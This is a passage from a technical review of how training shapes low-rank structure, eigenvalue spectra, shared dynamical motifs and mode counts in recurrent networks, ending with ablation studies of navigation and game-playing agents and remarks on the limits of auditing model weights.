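This derivation assumes a linear network, very long trials and a very large number of units. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, extended the argument to nonlinear networks of finite size and ordinary trials, where the gradient is a sum over time of the same kind of product, sensitivity times activity. They proved that the r-th singular value of the gradient cannot exceed the r-th singular value of the activity multiplied by the largest singular value of the sensitivity. The same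 bound holds with activity and sensitivity exchanged, so if either stays close to a few directions during a trial, the update must too. In their simulations, the singular values of both fell off roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic network. *KPFlow* (2025) also attributes the collapse to few dimensions in nonlinear and gated networks to a bottleneck in the gradient. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) derives a closed set of equations for how the overlaps between a low-rank network's vectors change during training, including in networks with nonlinear units.

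### Eigenvalues that leave the bulk

The linear task above needs no memory, because only the settled output counts. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training creates a memory. The networks receive random noise and must output a running total in which old inputs fade at a rate c*. With c* = 0.2, the memory lasts five times as long as that of a unit on its own, and W needs an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to sustain it. The eigenvectors of W are the dynamical modes of a linear network, so the analysis concerns how training creates one slow dynamical mode.

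The weights start small and random, and the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix W fill a small disc around zero, called the bulk. The input and readout vectors then strengthen each other and turn towards a common direction. W gains a rank-one component along that direction, and its eigenvalue grows until it leaves the disc. From then on, two numbers describe training, the outlier eigenvalue and the strength that the input and readout vectors share. The predicted path closely matched a simulation with 250 units, where W has 62,500 entries.

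The loss barely changes while the vectors align, and then it drops sharply. Smaller initial weights delay the drop, but the delay grows slowly. By the paper's formula, making the weights ten times smaller, from 0.2 to 0.02, raises the escape time from about 1.9 to 3.3 units of training time. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds the same alignment in networks trained to recall a stimulus. Gradient descent from small weights aligns the recurrent, input and output weights along one direction, but the recurrent weights become unstable unless the training procedure constrains them.

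A fading oscillation requires a pair of complex eigenvalues. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in mirrored pairs, so a real eigenvalue cannot leave the real axis alone. When the initial weights were very small, one outlier eigenvalue emerged along the negative real axis, a second followed, and the two collided and moved off the axis together. With larger initial weights, the outliers took other paths. When the target combined three different rates of fading, two outliers appeared as a complex pair, collided on the real axis, separated, collided again and then returned to the axis. Anyone who saved only a few copies of the network during training would have trouble telling the outliers apart.

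The theory is also less complete for these harder targets. For the oscillation, a two-unit model with eight parameters reproduced the training of a 250-unit network, but only after the researchers placed two outliers outside the bulk by hand. They have no equations for the collisions in the three-rate task.

Training does not always produce outlier eigenvalues. If the initial weights are strong enough that the disc already contains the required eigenvalue, the network can learn by slightly adjusting how it mixes its existing timescales. With a disc of radius 0.98 and a required eigenvalue of 0.7, no eigenvalue moved visibly during training. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that whether the dynamics become low-dimensional depends on gradient descent and the starting weights as well as the task.

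They also give a completely different solution, a chain in which each unit passes its activity to the next. With suitable input and readout weights, its error falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. A chain of 250 units with equal connections has 249 equally strong modes, so a truncation test would show no natural place to cut. All its eigenvalues are zero, so an analyst looking for a slow one would find none. Gradient descent from small random weights does not reach this solution, which means that accounts of memory based on a few modes depend a good deal on how researchers usually train their networks.

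### Whether learning stays in one subspace

A low-rank ΔW at the end of training leaves open how the network got there. Early updates might use some directions and later updates others. To examine this, Pellegrino and colleagues stack the weight matrices from successive points in training into a three-dimensional table. The table has tensor rank R if R fixed patterns are enough to write the matrix at every step k:

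W(k) = c₁(k) a₁b₁ᵀ + … + c_R(k) a_R b_Rᵀ

The vectors a and b stay the same during training and only the strengths c change, so low tensor rank is a stronger condition than low rank at each step.

They tested it on a network that learned to push a simulated hand towards a target. This first training produced a change of rank 3. The network then did 50 ordinary trials, 100 trials in which a force pushed the hand sideways in proportion to its speed, and 100 trials without the force. This retraining had tensor rank 2, so it stayed in one small subspace throughout. That subspace differed from the first one, so the two stages together have at most five components.

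The retraining changes were also much smaller, although they altered the behaviour being studied. When the researchers decomposed the full weights, they saw only the three components from the first training. They found the other two by subtracting the pre-retraining weights. An auditor who has only a model's final weights could miss a late adjustment for the same reason.

The theory supports a fixed subspace less strongly than the experiment does. For a linear network with m inputs, d outputs and initial weights of rank R₀, Pellegrino and colleagues proved that the rank of W never exceeds 2R₀ + m + d, and that the tensor rank never exceeds the square of that number. With one input, one output and no initial weights, the limits are 2 and 4. With R₀ = 3, two inputs and two outputs, they are 10 and 100. If the initial weights are random and full-rank, the first limit exceeds the number of units,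 so it does not constrain the rank. The theorem about singular values still applies, but it limits each update separately.

The team also fitted such networks to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey learning to reach against a force. Five components predicted held-out activity about as well as a model whose weights could change freely on every trial. But a model with constant weights explained only about 5% less of the variance, which leaves little for learning to explain. The fit also assumes that the inputs to the recorded area stay the same across trials of one type. If the inputs change, those changes could explain the same data.

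### One task, many spectra

The evidence so far suggests that a few modes are enough, but this doesn't mean that every network trained on a task will have the same few. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained networks of 50 units on four tasks with two inputs. In three tasks, the output had to switch on and stay on after pulses at both inputs (AND), at either or both (OR), or at exactly one (XOR). In the fourth, one input switched the output on and the other switched it off. For each task, she trained more than 20 networks from each of two kinds of random starting matrix.

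Training changed the standard deviation of the recurrent weights by less than 0.5%, so its effects would be hard to see in a histogram of the weights. They were clearer in the eigenvalues, a few of which moved outside the unit circle while most stayed inside. In more than 70% of the AND and XOR networks, at least three eigenvalues lay outside, usually one real eigenvalue and one complex pair. In about 10%, the eigenvalues outside the circle were all real, and in fewer than 10% they included more than two complex pairs.

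These differences correspond to different activity behind the same output. After a pulse at only one input, an AND network has to keep its output at zero. In some networks, the units settled at constant levels that cancelled in the readout. In others, they oscillated in ways that cancelled, and in a third group they fell silent.

The starting matrix affected how many outliers the trained networks had. OR needs only one eigenvalue with a real part above 1, and networks that started from ordinary random matrices usually had just one real outlier. Networks that started from orthogonal matrices, whose eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle, mostly had three, probably because training could easily push extra eigenvalues outside the circle. No combination of pulses in the task excited the extra modes, so counting outliers would overstate how many modes the task uses.

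Jarne's results do not contradict those of Schuessler and colleagues, because she did not truncate ΔW. Each of her networks could have a low-rank change and still differ from the others. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) reports the same variety in networks of 500 units, so it is not limited to networks of 50. The variety does depend on the task, because training can find more solutions when the task constrains the network less. In the 2019 study, all the networks that learned to oscillate for a fixed time used the same mechanism, a self-sustaining cycle. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports more variation for rhythms with a wide permitted frequency band.

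### FORCE and full-FORCE

The training method can also limit how many modes a network learns. An older method called FORCE keeps the random recurrent matrix fixed, feeds the output back into the network through a fixed vector u, and adjusts only the readout w. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic point out that this amounts to adding a rank-one term, uwᵀ, to the matrix. A FORCE-trained network that performs its task therefore does so with a single learned mode, but the method doesn't allow it to learn more than one.

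*full-FORCE* (DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues, 2017) removed the restriction. It uses a second random network, which receives the desired output as an extra input. Training adjusts all the recurrent connections of the first network so that the input each unit gets from its neighbours matches the combined input that the corresponding unit in the second network gets from its neighbours and the desired output. The first network thus learns to generate the desired output's contribution internally.

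The test task was a wave that speeds up for one second, runs the same pattern backwards for the next, and repeats. The researchers compared two networks of 300 units that had learned it almost equally well, with errors of 0.00012 for FORCE and 0.00010 for full-FORCE, and found that their spectra clearly differed. The random matrix had eigenvalues spread over a disc of radius 1.5. The FORCE network's eigenvalues were still close to that disc, whereas most of the full-FORCE network's eigenvalues lay in a smaller area nearer to zero.

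In this comparison, the recurrent weights of the full-FORCE network started at zero, so its eigenvalues shrank only relative to the second network's matrix, not from their own starting values. The FORCE network was one of the rare successes at this size. DePasquale and colleagues also plotted eigenvalues rather than singular values, so their result does not show how many modes the full-FORCE change contains.

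Their explanation of the difference applies beyond this comparison. Two networks with nearly the same activity can have quite different weights, because a mismatch along an activity component can change the fitted weights considerably once it is about as large as the square root of that component's variance. For a component with a variance of 0.0001, a mismatch of 0.01 is enough. Such components look negligible in a plot of variance explained, yet they contain the fluctuations that are hardest to stabilise. Full-FORCE can use the extra connections to suppress these fluctuations. It learned the wave reliably with 200 units, where FORCE needed 400, and its networks were less affected by noise. A rank-one change can be enough for the task but leave a network more fragile than a change to the full matrix would.

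### Inputs outside the training range

Networks that behave alike on the training task can behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. Jarne gave her AND networks a second pulse at one input after the output had switched on, which had not happened in training. Their responses varied, and she found no general rule for them.

DePasquale and colleagues trained two networks of 1,000 units to compare pulses separated by 0.1 to 1 second. For one of them, an auxiliary network used in training also received a hint, a constant signal equal to the size of the first pulse. Within the training range, the network trained without the hint was right on 71% of trials and the one trained with it on 95%. When the delays ranged from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds, accuracy was 53% without the hint and 94% with it. The hint led training to a solution that holds the first pulse as a steady state,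 which works for almost any delay. The networks already differed in accuracy within the training range, so the contrast is less clean than Jarne's, but it connects a particular internal mechanism to behaviour outside that range.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) used extrapolation more systematically to expose qualitatively different solutions to one task. The variety came from only a handful of dynamical mechanisms, and features of the activity on training inputs partly predicted which one a network had. This suggests that a network's internals can help predict its behaviour, but only partly. The truncation experiments cannot settle the matter, because Schuessler and colleagues measured loss only on the trained tasks. A truncated network that does well on those tasks can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Hawes and Nolan's agent did.

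### Harder tasks

Schuessler and colleagues tested one task from outside neuroscience, judging whether film reviews were favourable. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that control what it stores, with two layers of 256 units. When they kept the initial weights whole, 10 modes of each weight change were enough to reach the final accuracy, but when they truncated the complete weight matrices instead, they needed more than half of the 256 modes. This is good evidence that low-rank changes are not confined to tasks built from pulses and delays. However, the network's output was still narrow, even though it read thousands of different words, and in the team's theory the readout is one of the two things that determine how the weights can change.

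A network that has to predict the next word, or control an agent with many goals, needs a much richer output. Clark and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of earlier work. They report that large networks trained on simple tasks often show a fixed number of outlier eigenvalues, while studies of large networks trained on real-world tasks suggest that the number of significant modes grows with network size.

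## Experiments on networks trained on many tasks

In theory, the number of modes can level off as a network learns more tasks, if the tasks share parts. Researchers can study trained networks to see how much sharing happens, but they have usually trained one network per task, as Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) note in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. In an important exception, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks.

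### Twenty tasks in one network

The tasks come from experiments on memory, decision-making and self-control in animals. In the Go task, the network must point in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it must point the opposite way. Delayed versions add a wait during which the network has to remember the direction. Other tasks ask which of two stimuli is stronger or whether two stimuli match. The network has 256 units. It receives the stimuli, a signal for when to wait, and 20 rule inputs, one per task, of which exactly one is on. During training, trials of all 20 tasks came in random order.

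Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's response varied across the conditions of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles, which gave about 15 clusters. Silencing one cluster at a time usually impaired only one family of tasks. One cluster mattered for the Anti tasks, and two others each mattered for decisions about a different one of the two sensory channels.

In two of the tasks, the network must judge one sensory channel and ignore the other. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, a second group mainly in the second, and a third group in both. Silencing the first group destroyed performance on the first task but left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing the third group harmed all the decision tasks. The first two groups select the relevant input and pass it to the third, which computes the decision.

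The team also tested for reuse by combining rule inputs. Delayed Anti should equal Anti plus whatever turns Go into Delayed Go. The network performed Delayed Anti well when given the input Anti + Delayed Go − Go, a combination it had never received in training. The same method failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relations between its tasks.

How much the tasks overlap also depends on whether networks learn them one after another or all at once. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks, most units took part in both channel-selection tasks, and the private groups of units used for only one of them nearly disappeared. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks resembled these networks more than the ones trained on all tasks at once.

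### Attractors that several tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues wanted to know why silencing a cluster harms some tasks and spares others. They trained networks, mostly of 128 or 256 units, on 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods in which the input stays constant, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response. Within each period, the network follows a fixed update rule, so its fixed points show where the activity is heading. A *dynamical motif* is the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation. It is a larger unit than a dynamical mode, which describes one direction near one fixed point.

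To remember a direction, for example, the networks used a ring of fixed points, called a ring attractor. Activity outside the ring moves onto it and then stays roughly in place, so its position on the ring stores the direction.

The test of reuse works by changing one task's input gradually into another's. If u_A and u_B are the inputs for the same period of two tasks, the researchers gave the network

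(1 − α) u_A + α u_B

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, locating the fixed points at each step. If the two tasks share a fixed point, it should move smoothly and stay equally stable or unstable. If each task has its own, the relevant fixed point should jump, or its stability should change, somewhere along the way.

In a network trained on two tasks, MemoryPro (remember a direction, then point to it) and MemoryAnti (remember it, then point away), an approximate ring was present at every step. While the stimulus was on, activity moved toward a different fixed point in each task. Afterwards, both tasks used the same ring. Tasks also shared fixed points in networks that were nearly ten times larger and trained without noise, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

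In the 15-task networks, tasks shared some motifs but not others. Two tasks that sort stimuli into categories used the same two fixed points to remember the category, and several tasks that require remembering a direction shared a ring. But the fixed point jumped between a delayed Anti task and a task that required an immediate response towards the stimulus. Three tasks, an immediate Anti task and two immediate matching tasks, had periods unlike any in the other tasks, and this held across network designs.

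A smooth path is good evidence of sharing, but a jump is weaker evidence of separation because Driscoll and colleagues checked only straight paths between inputs. Another path might connect the two fixed points without a jump. Their tasks also included no computation based on a sustained oscillation, which fixed points would describe poorly.

Silencing clusters of units gave more direct evidence. One cluster was most active during delayed responses, and silencing it harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In the intact network, the ring turns at the end of the delay, which lets the readout access the position stored on it. With the cluster silenced, the ring barely turned, but the fixed points during the stimulus hardly changed. Silencing a cluster associated with Anti tasks disrupted the fixed points of MemoryAnti but barely changed those of MemoryPro. However, clusters do not match motifs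 exactly. The threshold that divides units into clusters is arbitrary, so for two of the six lesions the researchers silenced a pair of neighbouring clusters together.

They then trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze the trained weights, and trained only a new rule input. The networks learned the missing task. Pretraining on just two tasks, one with an Anti response and one with a memory delay, worked about as well. If the earlier tasks included no Anti response, learning was slow and variable, although networks could still develop a new motif for that response.

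Sharing on this scale may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that their networks are modular because the tasks are built from common subtasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that monkeys switching between three tasks represented the relevant information in the same subspaces of neural activity, but those tasks were also built from common parts.

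### Does the count rise with the number of tasks?

Yang and Driscoll and their colleagues studied units and fixed points rather than singular values, so their results do not give a number of modes. But reuse across tasks limits how many modes a network needs. A ring needs at least two latent variables, and therefore at least two modes. Ten memory tasks would need 20 modes if each had its own ring, but could need only two if they all shared one.

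Learning a task through its rule input alone adds no recurrent mode, because training changes only one column of the input weights U and leaves the recurrent weights W the same. This change shifts the activity to a region where the same W produces different behaviour. An auditor who examined only W would see no trace of the added behaviour.

The other extreme is a set of tasks with nothing in common. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a linear network, without recurrence, that has to pass 32 tasks through one narrow layer. Each task uses a single direction at right angles to all the others, so the number of directions needed rises in step with the number of tasks. In tests with widths from 1 to 64, each additional unit of width let the network retain about one more task, starting with the most common.

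The tasks followed a power law with exponent 2. If that means the k-th task is 1/k² as common as the first, then a network of width 16 drops half the tasks, but the 16 it drops make up only about 2% of the training examples. A truncation test scored on average performance could therefore miss the loss of half the tasks a network can do.

Most sets of tasks probably fall between these extremes. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice, and compared the subspaces of activity that the rule cues evoked. The subspaces for four of the tasks largely overlapped, although one of these tasks, a choice between three options, needed an extra dimension. The fifth task presented the options in sequence and used a nearly separate subspace because it required working memory. The number of dimensions therefore rose mainly when a task involved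 a new kind of demand.

Only a few studies have measured how dimension changes as tasks are added, and none used recurrent networks. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) tracked the path of the weights as networks learned one, two or three kinds of arithmetic. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples.) The leading principal component explained 70–94% of the variance in the path for one task, 55–77% for two and 49–65% for three.

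The effective number of directions is one divided by the sum of the squares of these shares. It is between 1.1 and 2.0 for one task and between 1.8 and 4.2 for three, depending on how the remaining variance is divided. The number seems to rise with the number of tasks, but it stays tiny compared with the number of weights. Three points are too few to tell whether it would keep rising or level off.

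*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) covers more tasks, in sets of 10 to 50, but measures dormant neurons, which are units that hardly respond to any input, rather than modes. Large agents trained on many tasks had much lower rates of dormant neurons, so training on more tasks seems to keep more units active. The number of active units does not determine the number of modes, because a thousand active units can all take part in the same two modes.

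### Counts inflated by copies

A network can have a large count even if it performs few distinct computations. It may repeat one computation several times, or the analyst may have chosen directions that split one computation into many pieces. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) gives a clear example of repeated computation.

They trained small feedforward networks to add numbers modulo a prime p, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 47, for example, 40 + 10 gives 3. Networks can solve this with waves. For inputs a and b, a wave of frequency k gives each candidate answer c the score

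cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is highest at the correct answer for every k, so waves of different frequencies add up there and partly cancel elsewhere. The modes in this study are the (p − 1)/2 available frequencies. Kam and colleagues counted them with the same effective number as above, using each frequency's share of the power in the input weights.

At p = 47, the mode count rose from 6.3 to 22.4 as the networks got wider, and the loss fell steadily. The count accounted for 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss. Someone who studied only this case would probably conclude that the network needs more modes to do better.

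The relationship did not hold when the team compared eight primes between 23 and 113. At a count of about 20, the loss ranged from 0.00019 for p = 41 to 0.488 for p = 113, a 2,500-fold difference. Across all the networks, width alone explained 92% of the variance, while the count explained 59%, or 36% when divided by the number of available frequencies.

The explanation is surprisingly simple. In networks that solve the task, each unit carries mostly one frequency. Suppose that each of h units picks one of K frequencies at random. The expected count is then roughly

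hK/(h + K − 1)

This formula has no adjustable parameters and does not use performance, yet it explains 91% of the variance in the measured counts. For p = 41, there are 20 frequencies, and the formula gives 17.4 even for the widest networks, which had 128 units. Measured counts were on average 13% higher than the formula's values, so a count of 20 at this prime means the network is very wide. For p = 113, there are 56 frequencies, and the measured count passed 20 somewhere between 16 and 32 units. A network at this prime needed about 27 units to reach 90% accuracy on new examples. A count of 20 can therefore come from a network with far more units than it needs, at p = 41, or from one that is barely large enough, at p = 113.

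Most of the frequencies are also unnecessary in principle. Kam and colleagues calculated that four are enough to make the loss practically zero at p = 47 if the waves can be as large as necessary. But training included weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. For a fixed total size of the waves (the sum of their squares), the correct answer has the largest lead over the others when all 23 frequencies are equally strong. The extra frequencies are therefore copies that each perform the same addition, but they increase this lead. Removing one should reduce the lead a little, whereas removing the only copy of a computation should break every task that depends on it. An analyst could use this difference to tell copies from new computations, although Kam and colleagues did not run the experiment.

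Their networks had one hidden layer and, unusually, squared each unit's input. They also learned one task in different sizes rather than many tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to compare raw counts between networks of different widths. The same caution applies to counts of directions in language-model updates.

### Counts inflated by the wrong basis

An analyst describes a network along a set of directions called a basis, and a poor choice of basis can hide a simple structure. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained 256 networks with different designs on the same 20 tasks. Among the networks that learned every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the minimum and maximum the clustering method allowed. The units' function f affected this number most. More than 80% of the networks had more than five clusters when f had no upper limit and could not go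 negative, while about 80% had only two when f levels off.

Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, had similar clusters of task periods, but this structure did not line up with individual units. This is because motifs that could interfere with each other tend to use activity patterns at right angles. If activity cannot be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when they have no active unit in common, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a network of two units. If activity can be negative, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, though both patterns use both units. Counting clusters of units would then give one group instead of two, so counting in the wrong basis can give too few groups as well as too many.

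Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, found a similar problem in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. These models use attention instead of recurrence, so the study bears on how training organises weights rather than on recurrent memory. Xu applied singular value decomposition to 20 successive updates to the attention weights to find the strongest directions among them. Each direction covers all the attention weights together, unlike the modes of a single matrix.

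A few directions stood out, and the "spectral edge" of the title is the gap between the strong and weak ones. In all 12 runs that grokked, the gap in strength between the second and third directions shrank 15- to 110-fold as two directions separated from the rest. A comparable change occurred in only 1 of the 24 control runs.

Xu shifted the weights slightly along a direction to find out what it does, and measured how much the network's internal activity changed for each pair of inputs. For addition, the changes across inputs were concentrated near a single frequency. One frequency held up to 40% of the power, compared with about 2% if it had been spread evenly.

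Multiplication looked complicated when Xu used the same frequencies, with only 5% of the strongest direction's power at the main frequency. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and this also works modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. When Xu arranged the inputs by these logarithms, the main frequency's share rose to 32%. Applying logarithms to the addition network reduced its concentration to 20–30% of the original value, so the transformation does not make every pattern look simple.

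The same direction looked diffuse when described in other ways. It was spread almost evenly over the attention heads, and its effect on activity had an effective rank of about 40 out of 128. Xu also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activity as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Different strong directions affected sets of features that overlapped no more than expected by chance.

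Xu then looked for reuse of modes across tasks by training one transformer on addition, multiplication and x² + y². The third task can be built from the other two, since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. In a network trained only on x² + y², 9% of the power was at frequency 26, the main frequency of the addition network. In the network trained on all three tasks, this share rose to 20%, and frequency 26 became the strongest. Xu interprets this as reuse of the addition mode.

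That reading is plausible, but the evidence is modest. Four fifths of the power lies elsewhere, and a combination of addition and multiplication features explained only 16% of the variance in how activity changed. Xu did not train x² + y² alongside only addition or only multiplication, which would show whether the shared frequency came from addition. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* instead emphasises separation between tasks, because their output weights were almost at right angles. The findings are compatible if the network shares an early step across tasks and reads out its results differently for each, but neither study establishes this.

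Subtraction shows how hard it can be to interpret a count. Its three leading directions each had a different main frequency, which could mean that the network uses several modes for one operation. But these directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones, so the frequencies may be the wrong basis. Xu reports this as a negative result. The algebra of an arithmetic task suggests which basis to try, but there is no such guide for language, and Xu calls discovering the right basis "the hard problem".

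## Ablations and dynamics of recurrent agents

An agent's outputs affect its later inputs. If it misjudges its position, it may stop in the wrong place and get different observations from then on, whereas a network reading a review receives the same next word even if it misjudges the current one. An agent's small errors can therefore accumulate, so agents are a harder test of few-mode accounts than most of the tasks discussed so far.

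### Keeping track of distance

Hawes and Nolan modelled their one-dimensional task on an experiment with mice. The track is 200 units long, and the agent must stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, the environment draws its speed at random. A cue signals the zone on half the trials. On the rest, the agent has to add up its own speeds to work out how far it has come, which is called path integration. It cannot move backwards, so it loses the reward if it overshoots the zone.

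The trained agent still found the zone when the researchers halved or doubled the usual speeds. An agent that only counted steps would have stopped too early at half speed and too late at double speed, so this agent was tracking distance.

The first two activity components were enough to work out the agent's location. To test whether they also control its behaviour, the researchers clamped them, replacing both values with fixed ones at every step. With the values for a place far from the zone, the agent never stopped on the track, even when the cue was on. With the values for a place in the zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. The two components therefore largely control the agent's main decision, which is whether to stop.

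At first, the weights seem to support an equally simple account. The two largest singular values of W are on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. Activity along the left singular vectors of these two modes follows location and contains almost no information about speed. Activity along later modes contains less information about location and sometimes much more about speed.

But the simple account explains only the agent's rough performance. The five-mode agent earned more than 75% of the reward and made its first stops near the zone, but it kept stopping after passing it. The table compares truncating W with keeping only the leading activity components.

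| | Rough tracking of location | Over 99% of reward | Unfamiliar speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes of W | 5 | at least 224 | more than 128 |
| Activity components | 4 | 15 | more than 35 |

The last column gives the number of modes needed for first stops about as accurate as the full network's, and the number of components needed for over 99% of the reward. At half speed, the 128-mode agent either never stopped or tended to overshoot. At double speed, heavily truncated agents appeared to earn more reward on uncued trials than at normal speed, but their first stops fell systematically short, an error that could not be detected from reward alone.

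The counts of 15 components and 224 modes differ because the two tests remove different things. Clamping removes activity but leaves W intact, so all 512 modes can still act on the activity that remains. Keeping activity within a few directions can require many modes. Finding 15 important activity components therefore does not show that about 15 modes produce them.

These mode counts come from one agent with 512 units. The team also trained agents with 64 and 256 units, but without mode counts for those, we cannot tell whether the count of 224 would grow with network size.

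### How weak modes correct strong ones

Hawes and Nolan suspected that the weak modes correct errors that arise when the speed changes. To test this, they ran the agent at constant speed, changed the speed for a single step, and measured activity in the first two modes. In the trained network, this activity overshot or undershot the value expected for the agent's new location, depending on where the agent was on the track, and returned to the expected value one step later. In a perfect path integrator, it would match the new location immediately.

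The researchers then repeated the test but truncated W just before the correcting step. With only two modes, the activity did not return to the expected value. Keeping four reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224. The strong modes therefore hold an estimate of location, and many weak ones together keep it accurate.

In a single step, the weak modes can change activity along the strong ones only through the function f, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Left singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so before f acts, the recurrent input along u₁ is the same with or without the other modes. Suppose the strong mode gives two units an input of 1 each, and the weak modes together add 2 to the first and subtract 2 from the second. The inputs are now 3 and −1. Their sum, which measures activity along the strong mode's pattern, is still 2, but f turns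 them into 3 and 0, so the sum rises to 3.

Over several steps there is a second route. The strong mode responds to the pattern v₁, and v₁ can overlap with the output patterns of weak modes. Activity that the weak modes create in one step then drives the strong mode in the next. Hawes and Nolan measured these links by rewriting W in terms of its left singular vectors. The strength of the link from mode j to mode i is

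u_iᵀ W u_j = s_i (v_i · u_j)

Modes 1 and 2 had strong links to themselves and weak links from many later modes. The researchers cut selected links and ran the agent at half speed without the cue. Cutting the self-link of mode 1 or mode 2 reduced the reward to zero, but cutting that of any mode from 4 to 10 had no effect. Removing the links from later modes onto mode 1 or 2 also quickly reduced the reward to zero, while removing links onto later modes preserved more than 99% of it.

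By this formula, the link from a weak mode j to mode 1 depends on s₁, v₁ and the direction u_j, but not on the weak mode's strength s_j. A small singular value therefore does not make a mode's influence on the strong modes small. An analyst with a complete description of mode 1 would know which patterns it responds to, but would also need the weak modes to know what information arrives along those patterns.

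### A second task in two dimensions

The researchers then trained an agent to find its way around a maze. The reward's location depended on which of five context cues the agent received, but the tests used only one cue. The agent could stop or move in any of eight directions. The first two activity components explained 66% of the variance and encoded location. W again had a few strong modes and many weak ones.

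With 16 modes, the agent earned the maximum reward on cued trials and part of it on uncued trials. With 64, it earned the maximum on both. Surprisingly, the simpler track required 224. The maze probably required fewer because an agent there can turn back, so it may find the reward despite a poor estimate of its position. Consistent with this, at 64 modes the agent completed considerably fewer trials in a fixed time than with more modes, and its first two activity components gave a poorer estimate of its location. Both measures kept improving as the researchers restored more modes.

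The single-step test gave the same result as it had on the track. After a change of speed, the error in mode 1 stayed below 0.2 units of activity in the full network but exceeded 1.0 in the two-mode version. The division between strong and corrective modes therefore extends beyond a straight track, although both tasks depend on path integration, where small errors add up. A task that does not accumulate errors may need less correction.

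### Reading only the strongest directions

An auditor who examined only the strongest directions in the track agent would learn that the agent tracks its location and stops when its estimated location reaches the zone. But the auditor would probably miss the sixth activity component, which explains 4.1% of the variance, even though clamping it cut uncued performance by 93%.

With the component clamped, the network's activity stayed on its usual path and single units stayed within their usual range, so the drop doesn't mean that the researchers had simply broken the network. Clamping the later components also had little effect on how well the researchers could decode location. The agent's activity still contained its position, but the agent no longer acted on it correctly. A component that links an accurate estimate to the right action matters a great deal to an auditor, but ordering components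 by variance ranks this one sixth.

An auditor can instead rank directions by the effect of removing them. This works better, but the ranking depends on the inputs. Clamping the third component, which encodes speed, had little effect at the usual speeds and became important only when the speeds changed. An auditor who tested only familiar inputs would have dismissed this component. Ranking by effect also requires a behaviour to measure, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective may not know which behaviour to measure.

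The same problem arises with single units. Hawes and Nolan could predictably shift where the agent stopped by altering fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by their effect on behaviour. They had to alter more units when they chose them by their contribution to an activity component.

### What training installed

All these results concern W and not ΔW, so they do not show that training installed 224 modes.

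Truncating ΔW could give a very different count. In a random 512 × 512 matrix, the strongest five modes hold only about 4% of the sum of squared entries, whereas the strongest 224 hold about 85%. If much of W₀ survived training, part of the improvement between 5 and 224 modes could come from restoring W₀ rather than learned structure. The film-review network of Schuessler and colleagues showed this kind of gap between W and ΔW.

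Training may therefore have spread the corrections over hundreds of modes, or it may have learned a few modes that use directions already present in W₀. One could distinguish these explanations by keeping W₀ whole, truncating ΔW, and running the agent at half speed. If ten modes of ΔW restored accurate stopping, the second explanation would be right.

An auditor would benefit from this only with access to the initial weights. An auditor with only the final matrix would be limited by Hawes and Nolan's finding that its strongest modes are not enough. Even ΔW for the recurrent weights would be incomplete, because the agent learned the task only when training could change the input, recurrent and output weights together.

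### Loops in game-playing agents

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a structure that many kinds of agents share. They trained simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs, which use gates to control what they store), and networks built on Mamba, a newer recurrent layer that some hybrid language models also use. Some agents crossed mazes on a 10 × 10 grid and could see only the squares next to them. Others played arcade-style games with automatically generated levels from the Procgen collection. The team used two training methods, one based on gradients and one that tries random changes to the weights.

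Each agent played the same level several times in a row. After each attempt, the agent returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on earlier attempts. After a few attempts, each agent settled on a route, and its hidden state went around a closed loop once per attempt.

A loop to which a system returns after small disturbances is called a limit cycle. To test for this return, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured the distance δ between them at each step. The average of

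log(δ_{t+1} / δ_t)

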